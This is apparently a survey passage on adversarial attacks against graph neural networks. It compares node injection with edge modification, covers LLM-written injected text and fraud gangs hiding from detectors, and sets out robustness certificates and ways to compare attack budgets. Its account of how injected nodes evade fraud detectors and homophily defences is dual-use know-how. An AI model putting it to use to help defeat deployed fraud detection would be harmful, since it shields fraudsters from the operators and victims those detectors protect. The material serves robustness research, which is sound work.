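| *Cluster Attack* | Part of the graph and the model's scores there | About 10,000 to 20,000 on Cora, for 3 to 10 victims | Four nodes and one edge per victim |
| Zhou and colleagues | The graph and its predicted label | About 540 to 820 per graph | 10% to 20% more nodes |
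| TIRBA | The area around the target and the model's scores | Not stated | One node and one edge per target |
| *PEANUT* | The graph and the outputs or internal representations of all its nodes | 1 | Up to 10% more nodes on citation graphs, with weighted links |

None of these tests includes a modification attack with the same access, so they can't show whether limited access favours injection. There is no obvious reason it should, since an attacker who edits edges can also query a model. Zhou and colleagues built their injection attack by restricting an earlier edge-editing attack that also needed only the predicted label.

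### Text that someone could write

An attacker on a citation graph or a shopping site has to submit text, which the defender's software turns into features. If the software uses a language model, the features for each text are a long list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can optimise an embedding directly, but most possible embeddings do not correspond to any text a person would write.

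*Intruding with Words* measured how much this matters on three citation graphs. In one approach, the attacker optimised the embeddings, then used a second model to convert them into text. On Cora, the embedding of the recovered text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 to the intended one. Adding HAO, which makes new nodes more like real ones, raised the similarity to 0.67, but the text remained incoherent. In another approach, the attacker asked GPT-3.5 for readable text that was either off topic, unlike the text of the target's neighbours, or a mixture of several topics.

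The table shows a GCN's accuracy under these attacks. Both text columns use MetaGIA, which places the new nodes by a method adapted from Metattack. The results for recovered text include HAO, and the last column shows accuracy under the most harmful of the three kinds of request made to GPT-3.5.

| Graph | No attack | Best attack with free embeddings | Recovered text, often incoherent | Readable text from GPT-3.5 |
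|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.19% | 31.14% | 65.77% | 80.78% |
| Citeseer | 75.93% | 21.45% | 65.11% | 73.28% |
| PubMed | 87.91% | 38.32% | 58.56% | 77.50% |

Readable text kept 11% of the damage on Cora, 5% on Citeseer and 21% on PubMed. Other ways of placing the nodes kept slightly more of the damage on Citeseer and PubMed, but still lost most of it. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one might write more harmful text.

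A third approach, WTGIA, starts from a list of harmful words and asks a language model to write a text that uses them. This gave a better balance between harm and readability. The attack transferred poorly when the defender used a different method to turn text into features, and an outsider would usually not know the defender's method. Defenders who used a language model to make the predictions were also much harder to mislead.

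*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that readable text could do far more harm on a graph of fitness products. The attacker had labels for only a small sample of products, none of which were used to train the target model. GPT-4o mini, a language model, wrote descriptions that fitted the product category but differed from the target product's description. The attacker then added several products with these descriptions, each with one link.

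An attack succeeds if it makes the model misclassify a product that it had classified correctly. With five new products per target, the attack succeeded against a plain GCN on 73.17% of fitness products and on 25.12% of history books in a second graph. TDGIA, which could choose its features freely, succeeded on 39.02% of the fitness products and 40.43% of the history books.

TDGIA could have chosen the features of any such text, so its weaker result on fitness products probably comes from its surrogate, which was trained on few labels. Lyu and colleagues show that its success rate drops when the surrogate and the target model learn from different data. On the history books, text that a language model wrote without any information about the target matched the full method, at 25.60%.

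The text attack did even better against EGuard, the homophily defence, with success rates of 78.86% on fitness products and 33.33% on history books. TDGIA's rates fell to 5.12% and 16.71%. The text had to stay within the right product category, which probably kept it similar enough to the target to pass the filter. Having to write plausible text can therefore weaken an attack on an undefended model but help it get past a defence.

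These budgets were generous. Products in the fitness graph have at most about eight links on average, so five new neighbours change a product's neighbourhood considerably. Lyu and colleagues also tested 20 new products per target, which raised the success rate on fitness products to 91.06% for the GCN and 93.90% for EGuard.

### Fraud gangs and fraud detectors

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, tested injection on real fraud data. In their scenario, a gang already has fraudulent nodes in the graph and adds new ones so that a detector will classify the old ones as honest. Their attack, MonTi, designs all the new nodes and links together and can give some nodes more links than others.

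The experiments used three graphs: news articles shared on Twitter, reviews from Yelp, and medical insurance claims supplied by an anonymous company. The number of new nodes was limited to a percentage of the gang's neighbourhood, meaning its fraudulent nodes and their direct neighbours. This was 5% for news and reviews and 20% for insurance, with a minimum of one node and a cap for large gangs.

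The table shows the share of fraudulent nodes that three specialised detectors missed. The attacker used a GCN as the surrogate.

| Data | Detector | No attack | TDGIA | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48.02% | 55.17% | 88.40% |
| News | PC-GNN | 55.62% | 60.72% | 89.36% |
| News | GAGA | 21.68% | 24.59% | 41.34% |
| Reviews | CARE-GNN | 29.79% | 30.08% | 55.59% |
| Reviews | PC-GNN | 59.13% | 58.33% | 94.21% |
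| Reviews | GAGA | 28.00% | 28.23% | 29.63% |
| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16.42% | 18.34% | 18.63% |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16.17% | 18.25% | 19.78% |
| Insurance | GAGA | 15.68% | 23.38% | 27.25% |

The choice of detector mattered as much as the choice of attack. MonTi made PC-GNN miss nearly all the fraudulent reviews, but it hardly affected GAGA on the same data. Even without an attack, PC-GNN missed more than half of the fraudulent reviews.

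The insurance results show that tests on ordinary GNNs can overstate the harm an attack would do to a GNN built for fraud detection. MonTi raised the share of missed fraud from 27.72% to 99.47% when the surrogate and the target were both plain GCNs. The share rose only from 16.42% to 26.80% when both were CARE-GNN, which was built to cope with fraudsters who link to honest nodes.

The attack worked better for larger gangs on the news graph. MonTi raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48.04% to 58.69% for gangs whose neighbourhood had at most ten nodes, and from 55.00% to 98.70% for those with more than 1,000. Part of this difference comes from the budget, because the smallest gangs could add only one node each.

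Choi and colleagues also tested a version of MonTi that gives each new node the features of a randomly chosen real article. On the news graph, this version kept about three quarters of the full attack's effect on CARE-GNN and two thirds of its effect on PC-GNN, but less than a fifth of its effect on GAGA. A gang could therefore do much of the damage against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN by copying real articles, without having to turn optimised features into text.

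The attacker's access is the least realistic part of the study. The gang sees the complete graph and some of the labels, which is plausible for public reviews but much less so for an insurer's claims. The tests also left out three detectors that can't process nodes added after training. An operator using one of these would have to retrain it to classify new nodes, so the attack would become a poisoning attack.

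None of these studies documents an attack on a deployed GNN. Choi and colleagues used data on real fraud, but they trained the detectors themselves, and their evidence that a gang could hide its fraud by injecting nodes comes from simulated attacks.

### Links that need consent

An injected node has no effect on a target until a chain of links connects them, and the attacker can't always create the first link. For example, if a friendship requires both people to agree, the target can refuse.

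The attacker can then attach new nodes to the target's neighbours instead, but this has less effect on the target. For example, a target in a two-layer linear GCN might have three neighbours, one of which has two links in total. A new node joined only to the target contributes to its prediction with a weight of about 0.22. If the new node is joined only to that neighbour, the weight is about 0.09, or 40% as much.

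Lyu and colleagues tested this situation by barring direct links to the target. With five new products per target, the success rate against a GCN fell from 73.17% to 32.11% on fitness products and from 25.12% to 19.32% on history books. With ten, it fell from 85.77% to 43.50% on fitness products and from 33.33% to 20.29% on history books. The attacker could still link to the target's neighbours without their consent, so a network where everyone can refuse links would be harder to attack.

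In some graphs no single person approves a link, but an attacker still can't add one directly. In both product graphs, two items are linked when customers frequently buy or view them together, so an attacker would have to generate enough purchases or views to count as frequent. In the news graph, two articles are linked when several of the same users have shared both. A budget of one edge may therefore require several accounts and many separate actions.

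### Links that carry messages the wrong way

A new paper can cite an old one without permission, but the citation affects how the model classifies the old paper only if the model passes information from the citing paper to the cited one. Kipf and Welling's GCN does this because it ignores the direction of citations. A designer could instead have the model pass information only from cited papers to the papers that cite them.

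Suppose each row of the matrix $\hat{A}$ lists the weights that one paper gives to itself and to its references, and that these weights depend only on its own reference list. After an injection, the new matrix and its $k$-th power are

$$\hat{A}' = \begin{pmatrix} \hat{A} & 0 \\ \hat{P} & \hat{Q} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (\hat{A}')^k = \begin{pmatrix} \hat{A}^k & 0 \\ \ast & \hat{Q}^k \end{pmatrix}$$

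where $\hat{P}$ and $\hat{Q}$ hold the weights that new papers give to old papers and to one another, and $\ast$ stands for entries that affect only the new papers. The upper right block is zero because no old paper cites a new one. The upper left block is the same as before the attack. However many papers the attacker adds, and however many layers the model has, the predictions for the old papers stay the same. The result also holds with non-linear layers, as long as each paper's representation depends only on itself and its references.

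This reverses the ranking of the two attacks. A modifier who can change an old paper's references can still make the model misclassify it, while an injector who only adds citing papers can't affect the old ones. This protection fails if, for example, the model also uses an average over the whole graph, or the operator retrains it on data that include the fake papers. It also prevents the model from using information from later papers that cite the one it is classifying.

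The same reasoning applies to social networks. If a model's prediction for an account depends on the account's followers, an attacker can create fake ones. If it depends on whom the account follows, the attacker again needs consent, because the target has to agree to follow a fake account.

Experiments that treat every link as two-way assume that neither obstacle exists. This is reasonable for mutual links such as friendships, once both sides have agreed to them. For citations, the model's designer chooses whether to treat links as two-way, so results on Cora or Citeseer may not apply to a system that treats citations as one-way.

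### When modification is the easier attack

Choi and colleagues repeat the usual argument for injection, that modification needs privileged access. But the gang in their paper is trying to hide its own fraudulent nodes. A gang that wrote the reviews could often reword or delete them without access to anyone else's account, and either change would count as modification.

In the news graph, suppose a gang controls enough Twitter accounts to link a new article to one of the gang's existing articles by sharing both. The same accounts could instead share the existing article alongside an honest one already in the graph. This would add an edge between two existing nodes, which is a modification. Both attacks need the same accounts and similar effort, but the modification doesn't require a new article.

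Hijacked accounts, the case Zügner and colleagues had in mind, also make modification possible. A hijacked account has a history and established contacts, and can follow or unfollow others without looking new. It may also be able to accept a friend request from a fake account, which gives an injection attacker the consent needed for that one link.

Whether an attack counts as injection or modification also depends on when it happens. A fake account is an injected node when it first appears. Once the operator's stored graph includes it, any later change the attacker makes to its links or profile is a modification of existing data. An attacker who registers accounts, leaves them unused for a year and then adds links to them would carry out both attacks in turn.

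These modifiers have far less power than the one in Theorem 1, because the owner of a few accounts can't delete a friendship between two strangers or change the words in somebody else's paper. The injector in Theorem 1 is equally idealised, since nobody can refuse its links. A realistic comparison would give both attackers the same accounts and count the effort each needs to create a link.

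## Guarantees against injected nodes and edited edges

An attack experiment can show that a prediction is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is safe, because a better attack may exist. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. If an attack breaks 30% of a model's predictions and a certificate covers 50%, the status of the remaining 20% is unknown.

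A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same, not that it is correct. Papers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

### How random deletion protects a prediction

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, applied a general technique called randomised smoothing to GNNs. It works with any GNN and has three steps:

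1. Make a random copy of the graph by deleting each edge with a fixed probability $p_e$, and let the GNN classify the target in that copy.
2. Repeat this many times and predict the class with the most votes.
3. Calculate how far an attacker could shift the votes. If the winner can't change, the prediction has a certificate.

For the third step, suppose an attacker adds $r$ edges. Apply the same random deletions to the clean graph and the attacked one. Whenever all $r$ new edges disappear, the two copies are identical and the GNN votes the same way on both. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most $\delta$, the probability that at least one new edge survives. If the winner has share $p_A$ on the clean graph and the runner-up has $p_B$, the prediction is safe when

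$$p_A - \delta > p_B + \delta, \qquad \delta = 1 - p_e^{\,r}$$

If $p_e = 0.9$ and the vote is 95% to 3%, $\delta$ must stay below 0.46. Five new edges give $\delta \approx 0.41$ and six give 0.47, so the certificate covers up to five. A higher deletion probability would extend the certificate to more edges but leave the GNN with less of the graph.

The vote shares are estimates from a finite number of copies. For graphs, Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies per certificate and estimated the shares cautiously, so that each certificate holds with 99% confidence.

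### Certificates for edited features and edges

The method can also cover added edges and altered features if the random copies include them. Earlier methods for binary data changed zeros to ones with the same probability as ones to zeros, which doesn't suit graphs. Cora-ML, a citation graph with 2,810 papers, averages about six edges per paper. Adding each possible edge with a probability of 0.01 would give each paper about 28 random edges. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore set separate probabilities for additions and deletions.

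The table shows how this affected the certificates for a GCN when the attacker edits features. Each budget is the largest number of edits the certificate covers, averaged over nodes. The edits can fall anywhere in the graph.

| Probability of removing a feature | Probability of adding a feature | Certified removals | Certified additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 3.4 |
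| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 18.7 | 2.1 |

Edges were generally harder to certify than features, and added edges were the hardest. Bojchevski and colleagues attribute this to most nodes having few neighbours.

The number of edits a certificate covers also depends on the method of proof. The condition above treats additions and deletions alike, but a more careful calculation separates them. If an attacker deletes $r$ edges, a random copy of the clean graph already lacks all of them with probability $0.9^r$. Only 5% of clean copies vote against the winner, so after the attack at most $0.05/0.9^r$ of copies vote against it, which stays below half for up to 21 deletions. For additions, the winner keeps at least $0.95 \times 0.9^r$ of the votes, which stays above half for up to six. With the same model and vote, the certificate now covers six additions instead of five, or 21 deletions.

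Bojchevski and colleagues point out that a certificate against deletions also helps an operator whose graph may already contain an attacker's edges. In this example, if the vote on the current graph is 95% and the attacker added at most 21 edges, removing them would not change the prediction. This also applies to injected nodes, because a node without edges has no influence on the others.

### Why injected nodes need a different argument

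A certificate that allows only a few edited features can't cover an injected node, which has 2,879 features on Cora-ML. A useful certificate has to allow the injected node to have any features and bound the chance that they reach the target. In a random copy of the graph, an injected node can influence a target only if the node and every node and edge on at least one path to the target remain.

Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, developed this idea for attackers who control existing nodes and can replace their features. They delete each edge with probability $p_d$ and hide all of a node's features with probability $p_a$. In a GNN with $k$ layers, the chance that a message from a controlled node $w$ reaches target $v$ is at most

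$$\overline{\Delta}_w = \Big[1 - \prod_{q \in P^k_{wv}} \big(1 - (1-p_d)^{|q|}\big)\Big](1-p_a)$$

where $P^k_{wv}$ is the set of paths from $w$ to $v$ with at most $k$ edges, and $|q|$ is the number of edges on path $q$. When both probabilities are 0.9, a message from a direct neighbour gets through 1% of the time. From a node two steps away, with a single path to the target, it gets through 0.1% of the time. The proof assumes that any message that arrives flips the vote.

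This certificate covers attacks that modify features but can't add nodes or edges. Scholten and colleagues note that their proof requires the graph's edges to be known, since an attacker who could insert edges might create any number of new paths. An injection attacker can insert edges, so a certificate against injection must cover every place where the new edges might go.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, dealt with this by limiting the attacker to $\rho$ new nodes with at most $\tau$ edges each, and by randomly deleting nodes as well as edges. Deleting a node removes all its edges but leaves its own features, so the GNN can still classify it. An injected node loses all its edges at once if the random deletion selects it. Otherwise, each of its edges can disappear separately, either directly or because the existing node at the other end loses its edges. With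 node deletion probability $p_n$, the chance that no injected edge survives is at least

$$\tilde{p} = \big(p_n + (1-p_n)(p_e + p_n - p_e p_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}$$

If both deletion probabilities are 0.9 and each new node has five edges, a new node loses all its edges 99.5% of the time. An edge added between two existing nodes disappears 99.9% of the time, since it survives only if both nodes and the edge escape deletion. The table applies the earlier condition, with $\delta = 1 - \tilde{p}$ for injection, to a vote of 95% to 3%. The budgets in the table come from the formulas, not from an experiment.

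| Random deletion | Certified edges between existing nodes | Certified injected nodes with five edges each |
|---|---|---|
| Edges only, probability 0.9 | 5 | 1 (5 edges) |
| Nodes and edges, probability 0.9 each | 615 | 125 (625 edges) |

The certificate covers almost the same budget for both attacks when the budget is counted in edges. If one injected node counts as one edit instead, the certified budget for injection is about a fifth of the budget for modification.

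Lai and colleagues use a slightly looser condition, $\tilde{p}(p_A - p_B + 1) > 1$, which would allow 132 injected nodes instead of 125. Their proof assumes that once every injected edge is gone, the rest of the random copy looks as it would without an attack. This is not quite right, because an injected edge may disappear because the existing node at its other end lost all its edges, including its original ones. (This objection comes from working through the proof, not from a published critique.) The two conditions agree when the vote is unanimous, so the error should have little effect on results where the vote is nearly unanimous.

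### Certified accuracy on the same graphs

Lai and colleagues compared their method with an adaptation of Bojchevski and colleagues' edge smoothing. The adaptation adds isolated nodes to the clean graph in advance, so that injecting a node can be treated as adding edges to one of them. The table shows results for evasion attacks with up to five edges per injected node. In the last column, a test node without a correct, certified prediction counts as zero.

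| Graph | Random deletion | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 3 nodes | Certified accuracy, 10 nodes | Average certified number of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Edges only | 80.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Cora-ML | Nodes and edges | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.9% | 100.6 |
| Citeseer | Edges only | 70.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Citeseer | Nodes and edges | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 31.6 |

The rows for edge deletion allow a direct comparison of the two attacks. With ten edges, the method certified no predictions, so the averages of 0.69 and 0.64 come entirely from single injected nodes. This means the method certified 69.1% of test nodes on Cora-ML and 64.4% on Citeseer against one new node with five edges. The proof treats every added edge as equally harmful, wherever it goes, so the same percentages hold for an attacker who adds any five edges between existing nodes.

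The certificate for 100 injected nodes has a larger budget than the one for five edges because its method deletes nodes as well as edges, which would also protect against added edges. The difference in budgets therefore doesn't show that injection is easier to defend against.

Deleting nodes lowered clean accuracy by 7.4 points on Cora-ML and 3.1 on Citeseer, compared with deleting edges only. The average of 100.6 nodes on Cora-ML requires deletion probabilities of about 0.9 for both nodes and edges. At these probabilities, a paper with six neighbours has none left in more than 99% of the random copies, so the vote depends almost entirely on the paper's own features.

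A network that ignores edges is immune to injection in an evasion attack, and it reached 69.1% accuracy on Cora-ML and 66.0% on Citeseer. Against ten injected nodes, the certified model's guaranteed accuracy is only 3.8 points higher on Cora-ML and 0.6 points higher on Citeseer. Lai and colleagues recognise the network without edges as the right baseline, and they discard deletion settings that make the smoothed model less accurate than it.

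### One attack on many targets

These certificates check each target separately, as if the attacker could build a different graph for each one. A real attacker must choose one set of new nodes and edges, and edges that harm one target may do nothing to another. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this constraint to certify many targets at once. An earlier collective certificate for modification attacks assumed that the set of nodes able to influence each target stays fixed, so it doesn't cover injection.

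The 2024 method limits the chance that target $v$ receives any message from an injected node. If $N_i$ is the number of paths of length $i$ from injected nodes to $v$, the chance is at most

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \big(1 - [(1-p_e)(1-p_n)]^i\big)^{N_i}$$

When both deletion probabilities are 0.9, each direct link to the target adds at most 1 percentage point to this chance, and each two-step path adds at most 0.01 percentage points. For a vote of 95% to 3%, the certificate fails once the attacker has 62 direct links to the target. An attacker with 140 new nodes and six edges per node has 840 edges, enough for 13 such targets if every edge links directly to a target.

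Lai and colleagues calculate the largest number of targets that an attacker could prevent from being certified, and certify the rest. The table shows the percentage certified among 100 targets that the model classified correctly, averaged over five random selections. These percentages are therefore not certified accuracies for the whole test set. Each injected node could have up to six edges on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

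| Graph | Certificate | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | 120 nodes | 140 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Individual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cora-ML | Collective | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 86.2% |
| Citeseer | Individual | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Citeseer | Collective | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

The individual certificate on Cora-ML falls from 100% to zero between 100 and 120 nodes because the proof in the 2023 formula can't certify more than 118 nodes at these settings, even with a unanimous vote. When the votes are all close to unanimous, every target loses its certificate near that limit.

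The collective certificate is also an approximation. Finding the exact worst case is too slow for large attacks, so Lai and colleagues let the hypothetical attacker use fractions of an edge, which makes the calculation faster but the guarantee more conservative. In a test with up to 12 injected nodes, the certified percentage stayed nearly constant under the exact calculation but fell by about 5% under the approximation.

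On Cora-ML, with an edge deletion probability of 0.7, one such approximation certified 17.8% of targets against 140 injected nodes, and a second certified 56.4%. The model and the attacker were the same, so the difference came entirely from the calculation.

### Certificates against poisoning

A certificate against poisoning attacks has to cover training as well as prediction. Lai and colleagues (2023) trained a new model on each of 1,000 random copies of the graph and combined the models' predictions by vote. Their stronger version doesn't count a model's vote when the target node has no neighbours left. Its proof also assumes that the attacker adds no more edges to a node than it already has.

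| Method | Cora-ML, clean | Cora-ML, certified | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge deletion only | 83.2% | 0% | 74.0% | 0% |
| Bagging | 74.4% | 0% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Node and edge deletion, all votes | 77.0% | 35.1% | 73.4% | 32.1% |
| Node and edge deletion, no votes from isolated targets | 81.9% | 55.4% | 71.7% | 42.8% |

The certified figures are for ten injected nodes with up to five edges each. Bagging, a method from image classification, trains each model on a random sample of the data. Its certificate doesn't limit the number of edges an injected node can have, so it covers a stronger attacker, which contributes to its poor result.

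All these certificates estimate votes from random samples, so they have a small chance of error that deterministic certificates do not. One deterministic approach, which Levine and Feizi developed for images, divides the training data into fixed groups, trains a model on each and predicts the class with the most votes. Adding or removing one training example changes only one group and therefore only one vote. If the winner leads by 21 votes, ten changed votes cannot overturn the result. This is harder to apply to graphs because the edges of one injected node may fall into several groups and change several votes.

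*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks with Arbitrary Perturbations* (2025) considers an attacker who knows all the training data and can change edges, nodes and features together. It seeks a deterministic guarantee for both node classification and graph classification. A certificate for this threat model covers modification, injection and any combination of the two.

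### What a small certified budget means

A certified budget is a lower bound on the attack size a model can withstand, so a certificate that covers fewer injected nodes than edited edges doesn't necessarily mean injection is the stronger attack. The proof may be looser for injection, or one injected node may count as several edges, as in the worked example.

An attack can do far less damage than a guarantee allows for. Lai and colleagues tested the poisoning versions of their smoothed models against an attack that used HAO, the method for disguising injected nodes. On Cora-ML, a model with an edge deletion probability of 0.1 and a node deletion probability of 0.7 had no certified predictions against ten or more injected nodes. Yet 50 injected nodes lowered its accuracy only from 81.4% to 80.8%, while an undefended GCN fell from 81.6% to 76.4%.

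A second model used a node deletion probability of 0.9. Its certified accuracy fell from 53.3% with ten injected nodes to 2.1% with 50, but its accuracy under the actual attack fell only from 77.8% to 76.2%. The proof assumes that a single surviving edge from an injected node is enough to flip a vote, but a GNN normally combines that node's features with those of the target and its other neighbours. This assumption probably explains much of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, though a stronger attack might do more damage to either model.

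## Attack budgets and threat models for a fair comparison

Researchers have not agreed on how many edge edits an injected node should count as, and the choice can change which attack looks stronger. According to *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, modification attacks usually get a budget equal to a small percentage of the graph's edges, and 5% of the edges in its version of Cora is 263 edits. Chen and colleagues allow an injection attack on Cora 60 new nodes with up to 20 edges each, or up to 1,200 edges in total. The modification attack therefore has more than four times the injection attack's budget if each injected node counts as one edit, but less than a quarter of it if each injected edge does.

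### How large the injection budgets are

Injection budgets look small as a share of the graph's nodes but much larger as a share of its edges. The table expresses the limits that Chen and colleagues set for attacks on all test nodes as both shares.

| Graph | Injected nodes | Share of original nodes | Edges per injected node | Average degree in the graph | Injected edges | Share of original edges |
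|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60 | 2.24% | 20 | 3.84 | 1,200 | 23.31% |
| Citeseer | 90 | 2.82% | 10 | 2.61 | 900 | 21.57% |
| Computers | 300 | 2.18% | 150 | 35.76 | 45,000 | 18.30% |

On these graphs, an injected node may have about four to five times as many edges as the average node, so an attacker who adds 2% or 3% more nodes can add about 20% more edges.

The published budget figures for Arxiv are inconsistent. The budget is given as 1,500 nodes with up to 100 edges each, but the listed percentages, 0.71% of nodes and 10.29% of edges, match 1,200 nodes. For 1,500 nodes, they would be 0.89% and 12.86%.

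Chen and colleagues describe their budgets as heuristic, based on the number of targets and the average degree. Zheng and colleagues follow the heuristic limits of the KDD Cup. On Citeseer, both papers use the same graph and the same number of injected nodes, but Zheng and colleagues allow 20 edges per injected node, while Chen and colleagues allow 10. The TDGIA score that Zheng and colleagues report there therefore comes from an attacker with twice as many edges.

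An attack budget that is small relative to the whole graph can still be large relative to each target's neighbourhood. This matters most in Chen and colleagues' second set of experiments, where the attacker had only 800 targets. They chose 200 that the surrogate model classified with the widest margin, 200 with the narrowest and 400 at random. The table shows how many new edges each target would get if the attacker spread them evenly.

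| Graph | Injected nodes | Injected edges | Share of original edges | New edges per target | Average degree in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 100 | 15,000 | 6.1% | 18.8 | 35.8 |
| Arxiv | 120 | 12,000 | 1.03% | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Aminer | 150 | 7,500 | 0.26% | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Reddit | 300 | 30,000 | 0.26% | 37.5 | 99.7 |

The attacks on Aminer and Reddit each increase the number of edges in the graph by 0.26%. On Aminer, that is enough to give every target more new neighbours than the average paper has in total, while on Reddit it is enough to raise each target's degree by a little over a third of the average. This probably helps explain why 150 nodes did so much damage on Aminer.

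On Cora, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues allows 20 new nodes, or 400 edges, against each group of 268 test nodes, which is about 1.5 edges per target. This can nearly double the neighbourhoods of low-degree targets, which have 1.53 neighbours on average, but adds less than 30% to those of high-degree targets, which have 5.23.

### Four ways to match the budgets

An evaluator could match the two attacks by the number of edits, the number of edges, the change in each target's neighbourhood or the resources the attacker needs. The table shows the budget a modification attack on Cora would get under each rule if the injection attack can add 60 nodes with 20 edges each.

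| Unit | Modifier's budget | Attack it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| One edit, with a new node counting as one | 60 edges | Injection |
| One edge | 1,200 edges | Modification, if new nodes are also limited |
| One new neighbour for an existing node | 600 edges | Injection |
| The attacker's cost | Depends on the prices | The attack that needs less new access |

In Theorem 1, the budget is the number of edits, and an injected node counts as one edit. The best argument for this unit is that an operator deals with a fake account as a single object. A moderator who finds the account can delete it along with all its edges, whereas 20 edges between real accounts need 20 separate decisions. But the unit strongly favours injection, because it doesn't count the new node's edges or features.

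Counting edges fits the way a GNN works, since a node can affect another only through edges. It also gave nearly equal certified budgets for the two attacks in the worked example on random deletion. When each injected node has 20 edges, counting edges tends to favour modification. The injected node has degree 21, including its self-loop, so a GCN gives each of its edges a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{21}$. If a modifier connects the same target to a node that had one neighbour, that node's degree becomes 3, including its self-loop, and the new edge has about 2.6 times as much weight. One modified edge can also harm two targets, while an edge from an injected node reaches only one directly.

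With only an edge limit, however, the injector could avoid this disadvantage by adding 1,200 nodes with one edge each. Each edge would then weigh about 3.2 times as much as before, but Cora would have 45% more nodes. An edge budget therefore needs a separate limit on nodes.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* measures robustness relative to degree:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{|V'|} \sum_{v \in V'} \frac{r_v}{\deg(v)}$$

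Here $V'$ is the set of test nodes and $r_v$ is the number of edge changes at node $v$ that the model $f$ can withstand. A value of 0.5 means that, on average, a prediction survives changes to half of the node's neighbourhood. The paper applies this measure to edited edges, but an evaluator could also count edges from injected nodes.

Dividing by degree makes sense because three new edges may outweigh the existing neighbours of a paper with few links and hardly affect a paper with many. When both attackers may add the same number of neighbours to each target, the modifier loses the advantage of harming two targets with one edge. The injector can still choose its nodes' features freely and, without a separate limit, use a new node for every edge, so measuring the budget this way tends to favour injection.

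In Chen and colleagues' direct comparison, the injector used twice as many edges as the modifier, but both attacks gave exactly one new neighbour to each of the two existing nodes at the ends of the modifier's edge. The comparison was therefore even in added edits and new neighbours.

Researchers usually study injection because modification needs more access. A budget measured in attacker effort would reflect that difference most closely, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues include the effort of gaining access in their budgets.

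The number of links each attacker can add depends on the prices assigned to links and accounts. Suppose a link costs 1 unit, a new account 10 and a hijacked account 50, and each attacker has 600 units. The injector can create 20 accounts with 20 links each, for 400 links. The modifier can hijack four accounts and also add 400 links. If hijacking an account costs 100 units instead, the modifier can hijack four accounts but add only 200 links. A modifier who already controls the accounts can add 600.

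Even if both attacks added 400 links, they would not be equally strong. The modifier's four accounts would have at least 100 links each, so in a GCN each of those links would have less than half the weight of a link from an injected account with 20 links. The effort needed for each attack would also vary between real systems, especially where links need consent.

### The feature range limit as a hidden budget

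None of these matching rules accounts for the features of injected nodes, except perhaps cost. In the benchmark's version of Cora, every node has 302 features. An attacker who injects 60 nodes can therefore set 18,120 feature values, each anywhere between −0.94 and 0.94, without using any more of the budget.

Chen and colleagues' formal limits for the modifier cap each feature change at $\epsilon$ and count it toward the same total as edge changes. Rewriting all 302 features of one paper would use 302 edits, while an injected node with 302 chosen features and 20 edges counts as one injection. Under the modifier's rules, that node would count as 322 edits.

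The range of feature values open to each attacker matters, as well as how much of the budget each change uses. Consider a one-layer linear model and a target with degree 4, counting its self-loop, and let $S$ be the sum of the absolute feature weights that separate the correct class from another. If a modification attack shifts every feature of the target by $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the most harmful direction, the score changes by $0.1S/4 = 0.025S$. An injected node joined only to this target, with every feature at ±0.94, changes the score by $0.94S/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.30S$, about 12 times as much, ignoring the weight that the old neighbours lose.

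If the injected node has 20 edges, its effect on each target falls to about $0.09S$, still more than three times the effect of the modifier's change. The node can affect 20 targets at once, although the same features may not harm all of them.

Chen and colleagues left feature edits out of their direct comparison because edge changes do more harm. That may be right when feature changes are limited to a small $\epsilon$, but it doesn't show how much harm a modification attack would do with the same feature range as the injection attack.

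A fairer test would give both attackers the same feature limit. The injector could start each new node as a copy of a real one and change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, as the modifier does. With $\epsilon = 0$, the injector can only copy real nodes' features, and any remaining advantage must come from the new nodes' edges. Raising $\epsilon$ gradually to the full range would show how much of the harm comes from free choice of features.

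The modification attack needs the same series of tests, including one in which the attacker can rewrite the features of nodes it controls, as a person might by editing the text of their own old reviews.

### Evasion, poisoning and the clean graph

Chen et al. and Zheng et al. both prefer evasion with inductive training. Zheng et al. argue that the most common real case is a model that its owner has already trained and deployed without publishing the details. Chen et al. add that an academic network grows every day, so a useful model must classify papers that were not in its training data.

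They argue in part that a transductive defender can memorise the legitimate nodes and so recognise injected ones. A defender who stored the clean graph could also compare its edges with those of the attacked graph and undo every modification. The transductive setting therefore makes evasion attacks of both kinds too easy to stop. With inductive training, injected nodes arrive together with genuine new ones, and the defender has no earlier record of the test nodes' edges.

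They also argue that unnoticeability has no clear meaning under poisoning, where the defender has no clean graph for comparison. Zheng and colleagues add that a defender who had one could train on it instead.

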